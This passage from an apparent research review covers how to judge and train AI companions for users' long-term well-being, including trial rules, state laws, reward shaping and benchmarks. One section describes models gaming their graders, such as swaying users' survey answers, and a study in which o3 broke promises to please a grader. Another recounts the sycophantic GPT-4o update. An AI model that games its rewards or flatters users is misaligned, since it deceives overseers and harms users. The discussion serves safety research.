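The numbers in such a rule are value judgments, and a company shouldn't make them alone. Researchers could ask users, former users, relatives and people who have never had an AI companion how much time with friends they would give up for a given improvement in mood. If half would accept a loss of at most 3 minutes and half a loss of at most 10, the researchers should report whether the verdict depends on which limit they use. Wren would fail under either limit, because its plausible range includes a loss of 11 minutes.

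Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from their plan, such as a faulty questionnaire. They should then disclose the change, as Zhao and colleagues did, and publish the planned verdict next to the new one.

### No effect found, and no effect shown

Suppose two trials both estimate a companion's effect on well-being as exactly zero. The first has 100 people in each group and a plausible range of −0.28 to +0.28 SD. The second has 5,000 in each group and a plausible range of −0.04 to +0.04 SD. The first trial would have missed many effects large enough to matter. The second shows that any effect is smaller than 0.05 SD, which is too small to matter under the rule above.

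| Plausible range for the main outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero, with a best estimate of at least 0.05 SD | Benefit |
| Entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 SD | No worthwhile effect |
| Entirely below zero, with a best estimate of −0.05 SD or lower | Harm |
| Anything else | Unresolved |

The accurate verdict for most of the small trials of AI companions so far is "unresolved," though that is unsatisfying after a year's work.

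A company needs a large, careful trial to show a benefit, but a small, careless one is the easiest way to find no harm. The rule therefore treats an imprecise result on a guardrail as a failure. Such a failure means only that the company hasn't shown its product to be safe enough, so the published verdict should make clear whether the trial found a harm.

A product that has no worthwhile effect but stays within its guardrails isn't a bad product. Plenty of people enjoy crosswords that do nothing for their well-being a year later. But the company shouldn't sell such a product as a remedy for loneliness.

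### Repeating the test after an update

A verdict applies to the product that people used in the trial. Companies change their models too often for a year-long trial after every update, so researchers need a quicker way to decide which updates matter.

The company can start with scripted conversations, which take days. The old and new versions both respond to several hundred messages, such as a request for advice from someone who is clearly in the wrong, a goodbye at midnight, and a user choosing between the AI and a friend's party. If the new version is no more likely to flatter users or discourage them from leaving, the old verdict can stand for now. If it does worse than a limit set in advance, the company can move randomly chosen users to it first and compare their mood, urges to use the AI and time with people with those of users still on the old version over one to three months. If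 those results come close to a guardrail, the product needs a new full trial, and the company should stop quoting the old verdict in the meantime.

Companies should always compare a new version with the one in the original trial. Suppose a company accepts any update that raises a sycophancy score by less than 5 points over the previous version. Five updates of 4 points each would raise the score by 20 points without leading to a new test. A full trial every two or three years would also catch changes that scripted conversations miss, including changes in the people who use the product.

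New features such as voice, memory or notifications should prompt the short trial even if the model hasn't changed. In the research that Petrova describes, both the gain in mental health and the damage to relationships were larger when people used the chatbot through augmented reality than through plain text.

Adam's Law has a similar trigger for children's safety. A company must assess the risks before it releases a new chatbot or a "substantial modification", which means an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The company itself judges which changes are material, at least at first, so companies would do better to publish their own thresholds.

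### What the law makes companies report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires chatbot companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The report must include only the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and what stops its chatbot from discussing suicide with users.

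A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have a million users in California, and one makes 8,000 referrals while the other makes 2,000. The second company may have happier users, or its software may miss most of the people in danger. In reality, the public couldn't calculate a rate, because the report doesn't include the number of users. It also doesn't show whether anyone called the crisis line.

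An earlier draft of the law would have produced more useful figures. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it required companies to undergo regular independent audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up suicide first. The last figure would have shown something about how the chatbot itself behaves. An analysis by the California Assembly also describes a ban on emotionally manipulative ways of keeping people engaged. The final law includes none of these requirements.

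Oregon and Washington also require companies to publish their referral counts and suicide protocols (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve state laws passed by September 2026 required companies to tell users that they were talking to an AI and to have a plan for users at risk of suicide. Most also added protections for minors, such as measures against emotional manipulation. These rules mainly govern how a product behaves, and a company can follow them all without knowing whether its users are better off after a year.

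*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must also assess risks before release and undergo independent audits.

| What a verdict needs | SB 243's annual report | Adam's Law, for children |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Nothing | Assessment of severe psychological harm |
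| Time with other people | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Dependence | Nothing | Limits on time and on certain messages, but no required measure of dependence |
| A comparison with life without the AI | Nothing | Not required |
| A new test after an update | Nothing | New risk assessment after a substantial modification |
| Handling of crises | Referral counts and protocols | Crisis protocol, with a parent alerted or direct access to a crisis line if danger is imminent |

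Because the law focuses on severe harm, a company could overlook a child who gradually loses touch with two of her three friends. Companies must describe how they tested for harm, and must justify their choice if they relied only on public benchmarks, so a company that had run a good trial could include it in its risk assessment. But the public gets only a general description of the company's safety measures. The Attorney General can obtain an audit report if there is cause, but must keep it confidential.

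If lawmakers ask for data on outcomes, the definition of a companion will matter. Gluck notes that California and Washington define companion chatbots by what they can do, which may include general assistants. Oregon's law covers only systems that are designed to simulate a relationship and that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal conversation. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, the participants' loneliness fell slightly. These participants mostly used ChatGPT for work, so a reporting law with Oregon's definition could easily miss them.

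## Training a system for reciprocity instead of engagement

A developer can use outcome measures and guardrails to train an AI companion that is more likely to pass them, as well as to judge the finished product. Researchers often describe the aim as reciprocity, or give and take in a relationship, but they mean at least four different things by it, and not all of them make good training targets.

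### Four meanings of reciprocity

Reciprocity can mean that the user and the AI respond to each other. *Socioduality* (Çögenli, 2026) proposes a way to check for this in a conversation log, using units of three moves, A₁ → B₁ → A₂. Suppose Martin writes that he is dreading choir practice (A₁), the AI asks what worries him (B₁), and he answers that he hates walking in alone (A₂). This counts as an exchange because the AI's question depended on his message and his answer depended on the question.

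Çögenli tried the method on three real conversations, with AI models as judges. The judges disagreed mainly about whether a reply had influenced the message after it. A bigger problem for training is that the method counts harmful exchanges as much as helpful ones. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and that she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. The method would still count these exchanges as reciprocal, because she and the AI were responding to each other.

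In the same study, "design for reciprocity" means that an AI should keep to the user's pace. People usually grow close by noticing how much the other person reveals and adjusting to it, whereas the AI companions in the study kept trying to make the relationship more intense. To measure this, judges could score the intimacy of every message from 0 to 10 and subtract the score of each user message from that of the AI's reply. If Martin's messages score 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the replies score 3, 5, 6 and 7, the AI leads by an average of 2.75 points. A developer could limit that lead, but rewarding an exact match would be a mistake because it would reward the AI for declaring love to a user who does so on the first night.

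Reciprocity can also mean a fair trade between the user and the company. Earp and colleagues note that anyone who talks to a commercial AI also has a relationship with its provider. The AI needs nothing in return for its help, but it can make a user feel that she owes it something, and any money or personal information she gives goes to the company. They compare the AI to a nanny. Caring parents who had to let a nanny go would still worry about how the child coped, but a provider has no such concern for a user unless it is profitable. Researchers can record the price, the data the company collects, the notice it gives before changes and how easily users can leave, though training the model will change very little of this.

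The fourth meaning of reciprocity is the user's give and take with other people. An AI could support it by asking Martin how his sister is, as well as how she has treated him. Researchers can measure it by adding questions about giving and receiving help to the daily survey of contact.

| Meaning | How to measure it | Value as a training target |
|---|---|---|
| User and AI respond to each other | Whether each message shapes the next | Poor, since quarrels and flattery count |
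| Intimacy at the user's pace | How far the AI's replies run ahead of the user's messages | Good as a limit |
| Fair trade with the provider | Price, data collected, notice of changes, ease of leaving | Low; contracts and laws can do more |
| Give and take with other people | Contact, and help given and received | The best, but slow to measure |

### Whether the AI has to care back

A developer can work on all of these without settling whether an AI can care about anyone. In their paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues argue that the user's perception gives a relationship its significance, and that whether the AI feels the same is "largely irrelevant". They recall ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room.

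*The AI Amplifier Effect* similarly holds that if an AI behaves lovingly and the user feels loved, the love is real within the user's experience, and whether AI can love becomes secondary.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether friendship must be mutual. For Aristotle, friends wish each other well for the other's own sake. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) contrasts this view with Epicurean and Confucian traditions that also value unequal relationships, such as those between mentor and student or parent and child. Earp and colleagues think a Confucian might still be wary of AI relationships, because an AI lacks the real feeling that the tradition considers essential.

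Other critics worry more that users misunderstand the relationship. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) accept that an AI adapts to its user, but distinguish this from the way the user changes. After two years, Martin himself has changed, while his AI partner has changed only in ways that someone outside the relationship can edit. People who mistake one kind of change for the other may give the relationship more significance than it deserves.

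The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the debate leaves out the provider. In an ordinary friendship, each person's contributions are their own, no outsider controls how they behave, and nobody can replace one of them while the friendship continues. AI companionship meets none of these conditions. Lange concludes that improving the AI's behaviour isn't enough, because the company could still rewrite the companion.

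Kirk and colleagues are probably right about most of the effects researchers measure. If talking to an AI makes Martin less lonely, it does so whether or not the AI feels anything. But his beliefs about its feelings can affect his life, for example if he stays at home because he feels guilty about leaving it. Developers should therefore train the AI not to claim that it needs him.

Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma in which frequently reminding users that an AI doesn't care about them may upset them, but without reminders they may trust it with more than they otherwise would. A trial could randomly vary how often an AI gives these reminders and measure users' distress and what they disclose.

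### Why adding up satisfaction favours reassurance

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose Nadia keeps asking her AI why a man she likes takes days to answer her, and a developer is choosing between two policies for how the model replies. Under the reassuring policy, the AI tells her each time that he is probably busy. Under the candid policy, it tells her that the signals are unclear and asks what she would need to know to stop wondering.

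With the reassuring policy, Nadia comes back for 20 sessions and rates each 0.9 out of 1. Then she finds out he was never interested and regrets the wasted months. The developer scores that outcome at −5. With the candid policy, she rates each session only 0.7 and stops after 6, because she has asked him directly and moved on. The developer scores that outcome at +5.

| | Reassuring | Candid |
|---|---|---|
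| Satisfaction, added up | 20 × 0.9 = 18 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 |
| Final outcome | −5 | +5 |
| Total if the outcome has weight w | 18 − 5w | 4.2 + 5w |

If the outcome counts for nothing, the reassuring policy wins easily. It still wins by 13 to 9.2 if w is 1. The candid policy wins only when

4.2 + 5w > 18 − 5w, or w > 1.38.

A developer can include a person's later life in the objective and still train the model to reassure her. Much of the problem comes from summing satisfaction over sessions, which again rewards engagement because every extra session adds to the total. If the developer averaged satisfaction over the sessions instead, the candid policy would score higher whenever w exceeded 0.02.

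Averaging session ratings isn't always right either. If an AI gives a housebound widower a good evening every day for a year, its average is no higher than it would be after one good week. It would be better to give ratings of single sessions little weight and base most of the score on measures of how he is doing after three months or a year.

### Three ways to train on later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ greatly in cost. The cheapest is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to well-being. These features include helping someone live with uncertainty instead of settling the matter too soon, inviting them to consider another person's view, and keeping sympathy separate from agreement. A reply that tells Nadia he is probably busy would score badly on all of these. An AI judge could score millions of replies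 this way, but researchers would first have to show that people who receive high-scoring replies do better.

A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict from the conversation so far how it will turn out. The developer can then use changes in that prediction as immediate feedback, instead of waiting months for Nadia's answer.

The most expensive way to train for reciprocity is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that end in less regret or more clarity. Developers then don't have to work out which of a hundred replies caused the outcome. But while raters can compare two replies to the same message, two conversations that each last three months will differ in their users or circumstances. One that ended in regret may have been with someone whose problem was harder to begin with. Developers would therefore have to assign users to different versions at random and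 compare the groups.

Detecting a fall in regret from 25% to 20%, as in the study of big decisions like Ruth's, takes about 2,200 people. In ordinary preference training, by contrast, a single rater can supply a useful comparison in under a minute.

### What the shaping formula fixes

A developer has to be careful when using predictions as feedback. If the model received the predicted outcome as its reward after every session, it would again score higher by keeping Nadia talking, because a prediction that stayed at +1 for 20 sessions would give it 20 points.

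Anderson and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping, a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The model earns a bonus only when the prediction changes:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ is the predicted outcome in each. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in the prediction. The developer sets Φ to zero once the case is closed.

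| Candid policy | Φ afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia first asks about him | 0 | None yet |
| The AI replies that the signals are unclear | +1 | +1 |
| She asks him directly | +4 | +3 |
| The follow-up answer arrives and the case closes | 0 | −4 |

The bonuses add up to zero, so the model ends with the same +5 it would have earned for the outcome alone. With the reassuring policy the prediction might fall to −3 before the case closed, but those bonuses would also add up to zero. In general, over T steps,

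Σ γᵗFₜ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term on the right is zero because the final Φ is zero, and the second depends only on where the person started. No policy can therefore gain an advantage by collecting bonuses, so the best policy stays the same while the model gets feedback after each step. Inaccurate predictions don't change which policy is best, but they can slow training, and a model whose training stops early may not reach that policy.

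Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that shaping doesn't define a good outcome. If the final score measured how fond Nadia was of her AI, shaping would only help the model win her affection faster. The guarantee also holds only if the real outcome remains part of the reward. Most users will never answer a follow-up, and a developer might be tempted to fill the gaps with predictions. The model could then earn a high score by exploiting the predictor's mistakes, whatever happened to the user.

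### Limits instead of weights

A single total has the same weakness in training as in a verdict, since a large enough gain can outweigh any harm. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend treating goals such as support, truthfulness and the user's agency as separate targets, and setting explicit bounds on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement. In its simplest form, the developer looks for the policy π that will

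maximise B(π), subject to Hᵢ(π) ≤ cᵢ for every harm i,

where B is the benefit, Hᵢ is the amount of each harm and cᵢ is its limit. Suppose the developer allows unjustified agreement in at most 5% of test replies, and has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Gain in well-being | Unjustified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and agreeable | 0.10 SD | 12% |
| Warm and frank | 0.08 SD | 4% |
| Blunt | 0.03 SD | 1% |

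The warm and frank policy gives the largest gain within the limit on harm. To find such a policy in practice, developers usually subtract a penalty for harm from the gain and raise the penalty for as long as the model exceeds the limit. At a penalty of 0.001 SD per percentage point, the agreeable policy still scores higher, with 0.088 against 0.076. Above 0.0025 SD, the warm and frank policy scores higher. A developer who guessed a penalty at the start and never changed it could easily have ended up with the agreeable policy.

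Developers can set limits on behavior such as how much more intimate the AI is than the user and how often it discourages the user from leaving. They should check these limits separately for isolated users.

Anderson and colleagues would also let users choose a role for the AI. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. A coach might notice that Nadia has asked the same question nine times, point this out and ask whether she wants a different kind of help. The balance between support and challenge should depend on the role, but the same limits on manipulation should apply in every role.

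### Late answers, private lives and simpler fixes

One objection is that good data on outcomes will always be scarce and late. If 1% of a company's two million users agree to follow-up questions and half of them answer, the company gets 10,000 answers. That is enough for about four comparisons that could each detect a 5-point fall in regret. By the time the company knew how those users were doing after a year, it would probably have replaced the model.

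Anderson and colleagues suggest asking people follow-up questions days or weeks later, and using the answers at first only to evaluate models. The answers would be used for training once researchers had validated them. Long trials could show which early answers predict how people are doing a year later, though researchers would have to repeat the check after training a model on those answers.

Privacy is a harder problem. To predict outcomes from conversations, a company has to link what Nadia wrote about her love life with how her life turned out. Anderson and colleagues want such data to be minimal and opt-in, and point out that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. That is fair, but the auction of Character.AI shows that users can't be sure who will hold their data in three years. Scoring individual replies requires less of this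 data, because once volunteers in a trial have helped to validate the scores, the company doesn't need to know how other users' lives turned out.

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by asking only for at least one widely available mode that users can choose, overrule and leave. They also think someone should audit the mode's labels and defaults, because these would still steer people.

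A company could instead leave the training alone and instruct the model to be frank. This is much quicker, and OpenAI did something like it in an emergency in 2025. Anderson and colleagues argue that such instructions will keep conflicting with what the model learned if it was trained to seek approval. The steering experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues partly supports this argument, because simulated users could easily undo written instructions about warmth.

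### Learning to please the new grader

A model trained on well-being scores may learn to raise the scores without helping anyone. It could sway Martin's answers by reminding him, just before his three-month survey, how far they have come together. It could also lower his expectations so that he regrets less. Or it could be slightly colder to unhappy users, who might then leave and never fill in the survey.

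*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can learn to seek approval for its own sake from a grader, the automated process that scores their output. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of capability training, before any safety training.

In one experiment, two copies of the same model were trained on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

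| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was much more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. It followed them even when it identified the conflict in its written reasoning. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on coding tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

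This kind of behaviour is hard to train away. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues the developer's goal and a model that pursues a high grade behave the same way and earn the same reward. More varied examples don't separate them if the second model correctly predicts what the grader will reward each time.

These experiments involved coding and honesty tasks, not companionship. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking depends on the setting, and a model that reasons about graders when writing code may not do so in ordinary chat. Finished products also receive safety training, which these copies of o3 had not received. The results are a good reason to test a well-being model for this problem, but we can't use them to estimate how often it would occur.

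A developer could adapt the experiment by training one copy of a companion model on invented documents saying that its grader rewards happy survey answers, and another on documents saying that its grader rewards the time users spend with friends. Both copies would then talk to simulated users who are deciding whether to go to a party. If the copies gave the same users very different advice, the developer would know that the model was following the grader more than the user's interests.

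The other defence is to keep some measures out of training. The model might train on users' reports of regret, while researchers also check how often users see friends and what their relatives say. If regret falls and contact with friends rises through two rounds of training, the model is probably helping. If regret keeps falling in the third round but contact falls too, the developer should go back to the second version. Developers should use held-out measures sparingly, because repeatedly choosing versions by the same measure gradually turns it into another training target.

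### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a written description of the character it wants them to have. The constitution says Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It also says Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

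Reliance on an AI is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test works for someone who asks for working code and doesn't want to learn programming. It is less useful for someone like Martin, because his years with an AI may have changed what he would endorse.

Askell and colleagues also argue for judgment over fixed rules. They suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't help the person, might come to see itself as something that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people. If they are right, a developer who penalised every emotional reply from a companion might get a model that was evasive about other things too.

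The constitution describes intentions and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. It also calls Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, so the company has an interest in people coming back. The document sets no target for loneliness, time with friends or any other outcome, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether the training has worked.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when short-term approval gained too much influence in training. An update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

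OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, so it relied on the favorable results and released the update. It then changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and began to withdraw the update three days after the release. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

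OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user ratings are good. This rule would probably have stopped the April update, but it might not catch a model that seems frank in a short test and slowly replaces a user's friends.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) gives less weight to time spent and clicks than to whether people finish what they came to do. But it also says OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, and have the same weakness as minutes of use.

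### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

Several groups have built benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for how models behave as companions. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 messages covering 31 kinds of behaviour and classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current products.

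A reply that reinforces companionship isn't necessarily bad, and Kaffee and colleagues say that users need both emotional support and appropriate boundaries. A developer who trained a model only to maximise boundary-keeping would get something like the chatbot Earp and colleagues describe, which responds to a lonely person's message by changing the subject.

*CompanionBench* (2026) scores replies for boundaries and safety on a scale where a model can't get a good mark just by refusing to talk about feelings. A reply gets the lowest mark, 1, if it encourages dependence or if it is a cold, bureaucratic refusal. To get a 10, it must warmly decline a clinical role, direct the person to real help when there are signs of a crisis, and avoid promises such as always being there.

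*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a benchmark of 100 messages. Ninety cover five risks, including excessive attachment, manipulation to keep people engaged, and encouragement of isolation, and the other ten are ordinary technical questions. Some of the emotional messages are reasonable and others are meant to provoke a bad reply, so the test can show whether a model treats every mention of feelings as a danger. But each conversation lasts only one round, so the test can't show whether an AI becomes more intimate than its user week by week, or agrees a little more readily each time she complains about her sister.

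All three benchmarks grade what a model writes but don't measure its effects on the reader. They are useful for catching bad updates quickly and for setting limits during training. But if developers train directly on a published benchmark, its scores will soon be a poor measure of how the model treats real users. Some of the test conversations should stay secret, and some should continue for months of simulated use.

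Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing a companion trained on long-term outcomes with the same model trained in the usual way. The nearest examples are mental health chatbots such as Ash. Its developers describe rewarding a model for improvements in health, but the study of Ash had no comparison group.

For a direct test, researchers would train two versions of one model, one on users' preferences and the other on later outcomes with limits on harm. They would randomly assign about 1,570 people to each version and the same number to no AI, then follow everyone for a year. Groups of this size would be large enough to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations.

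The trial should also include measures that neither version was trained on. If people with the new version reported less regret, but their friends saw no more of them than before, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to improve what people report more than it improves their lives.
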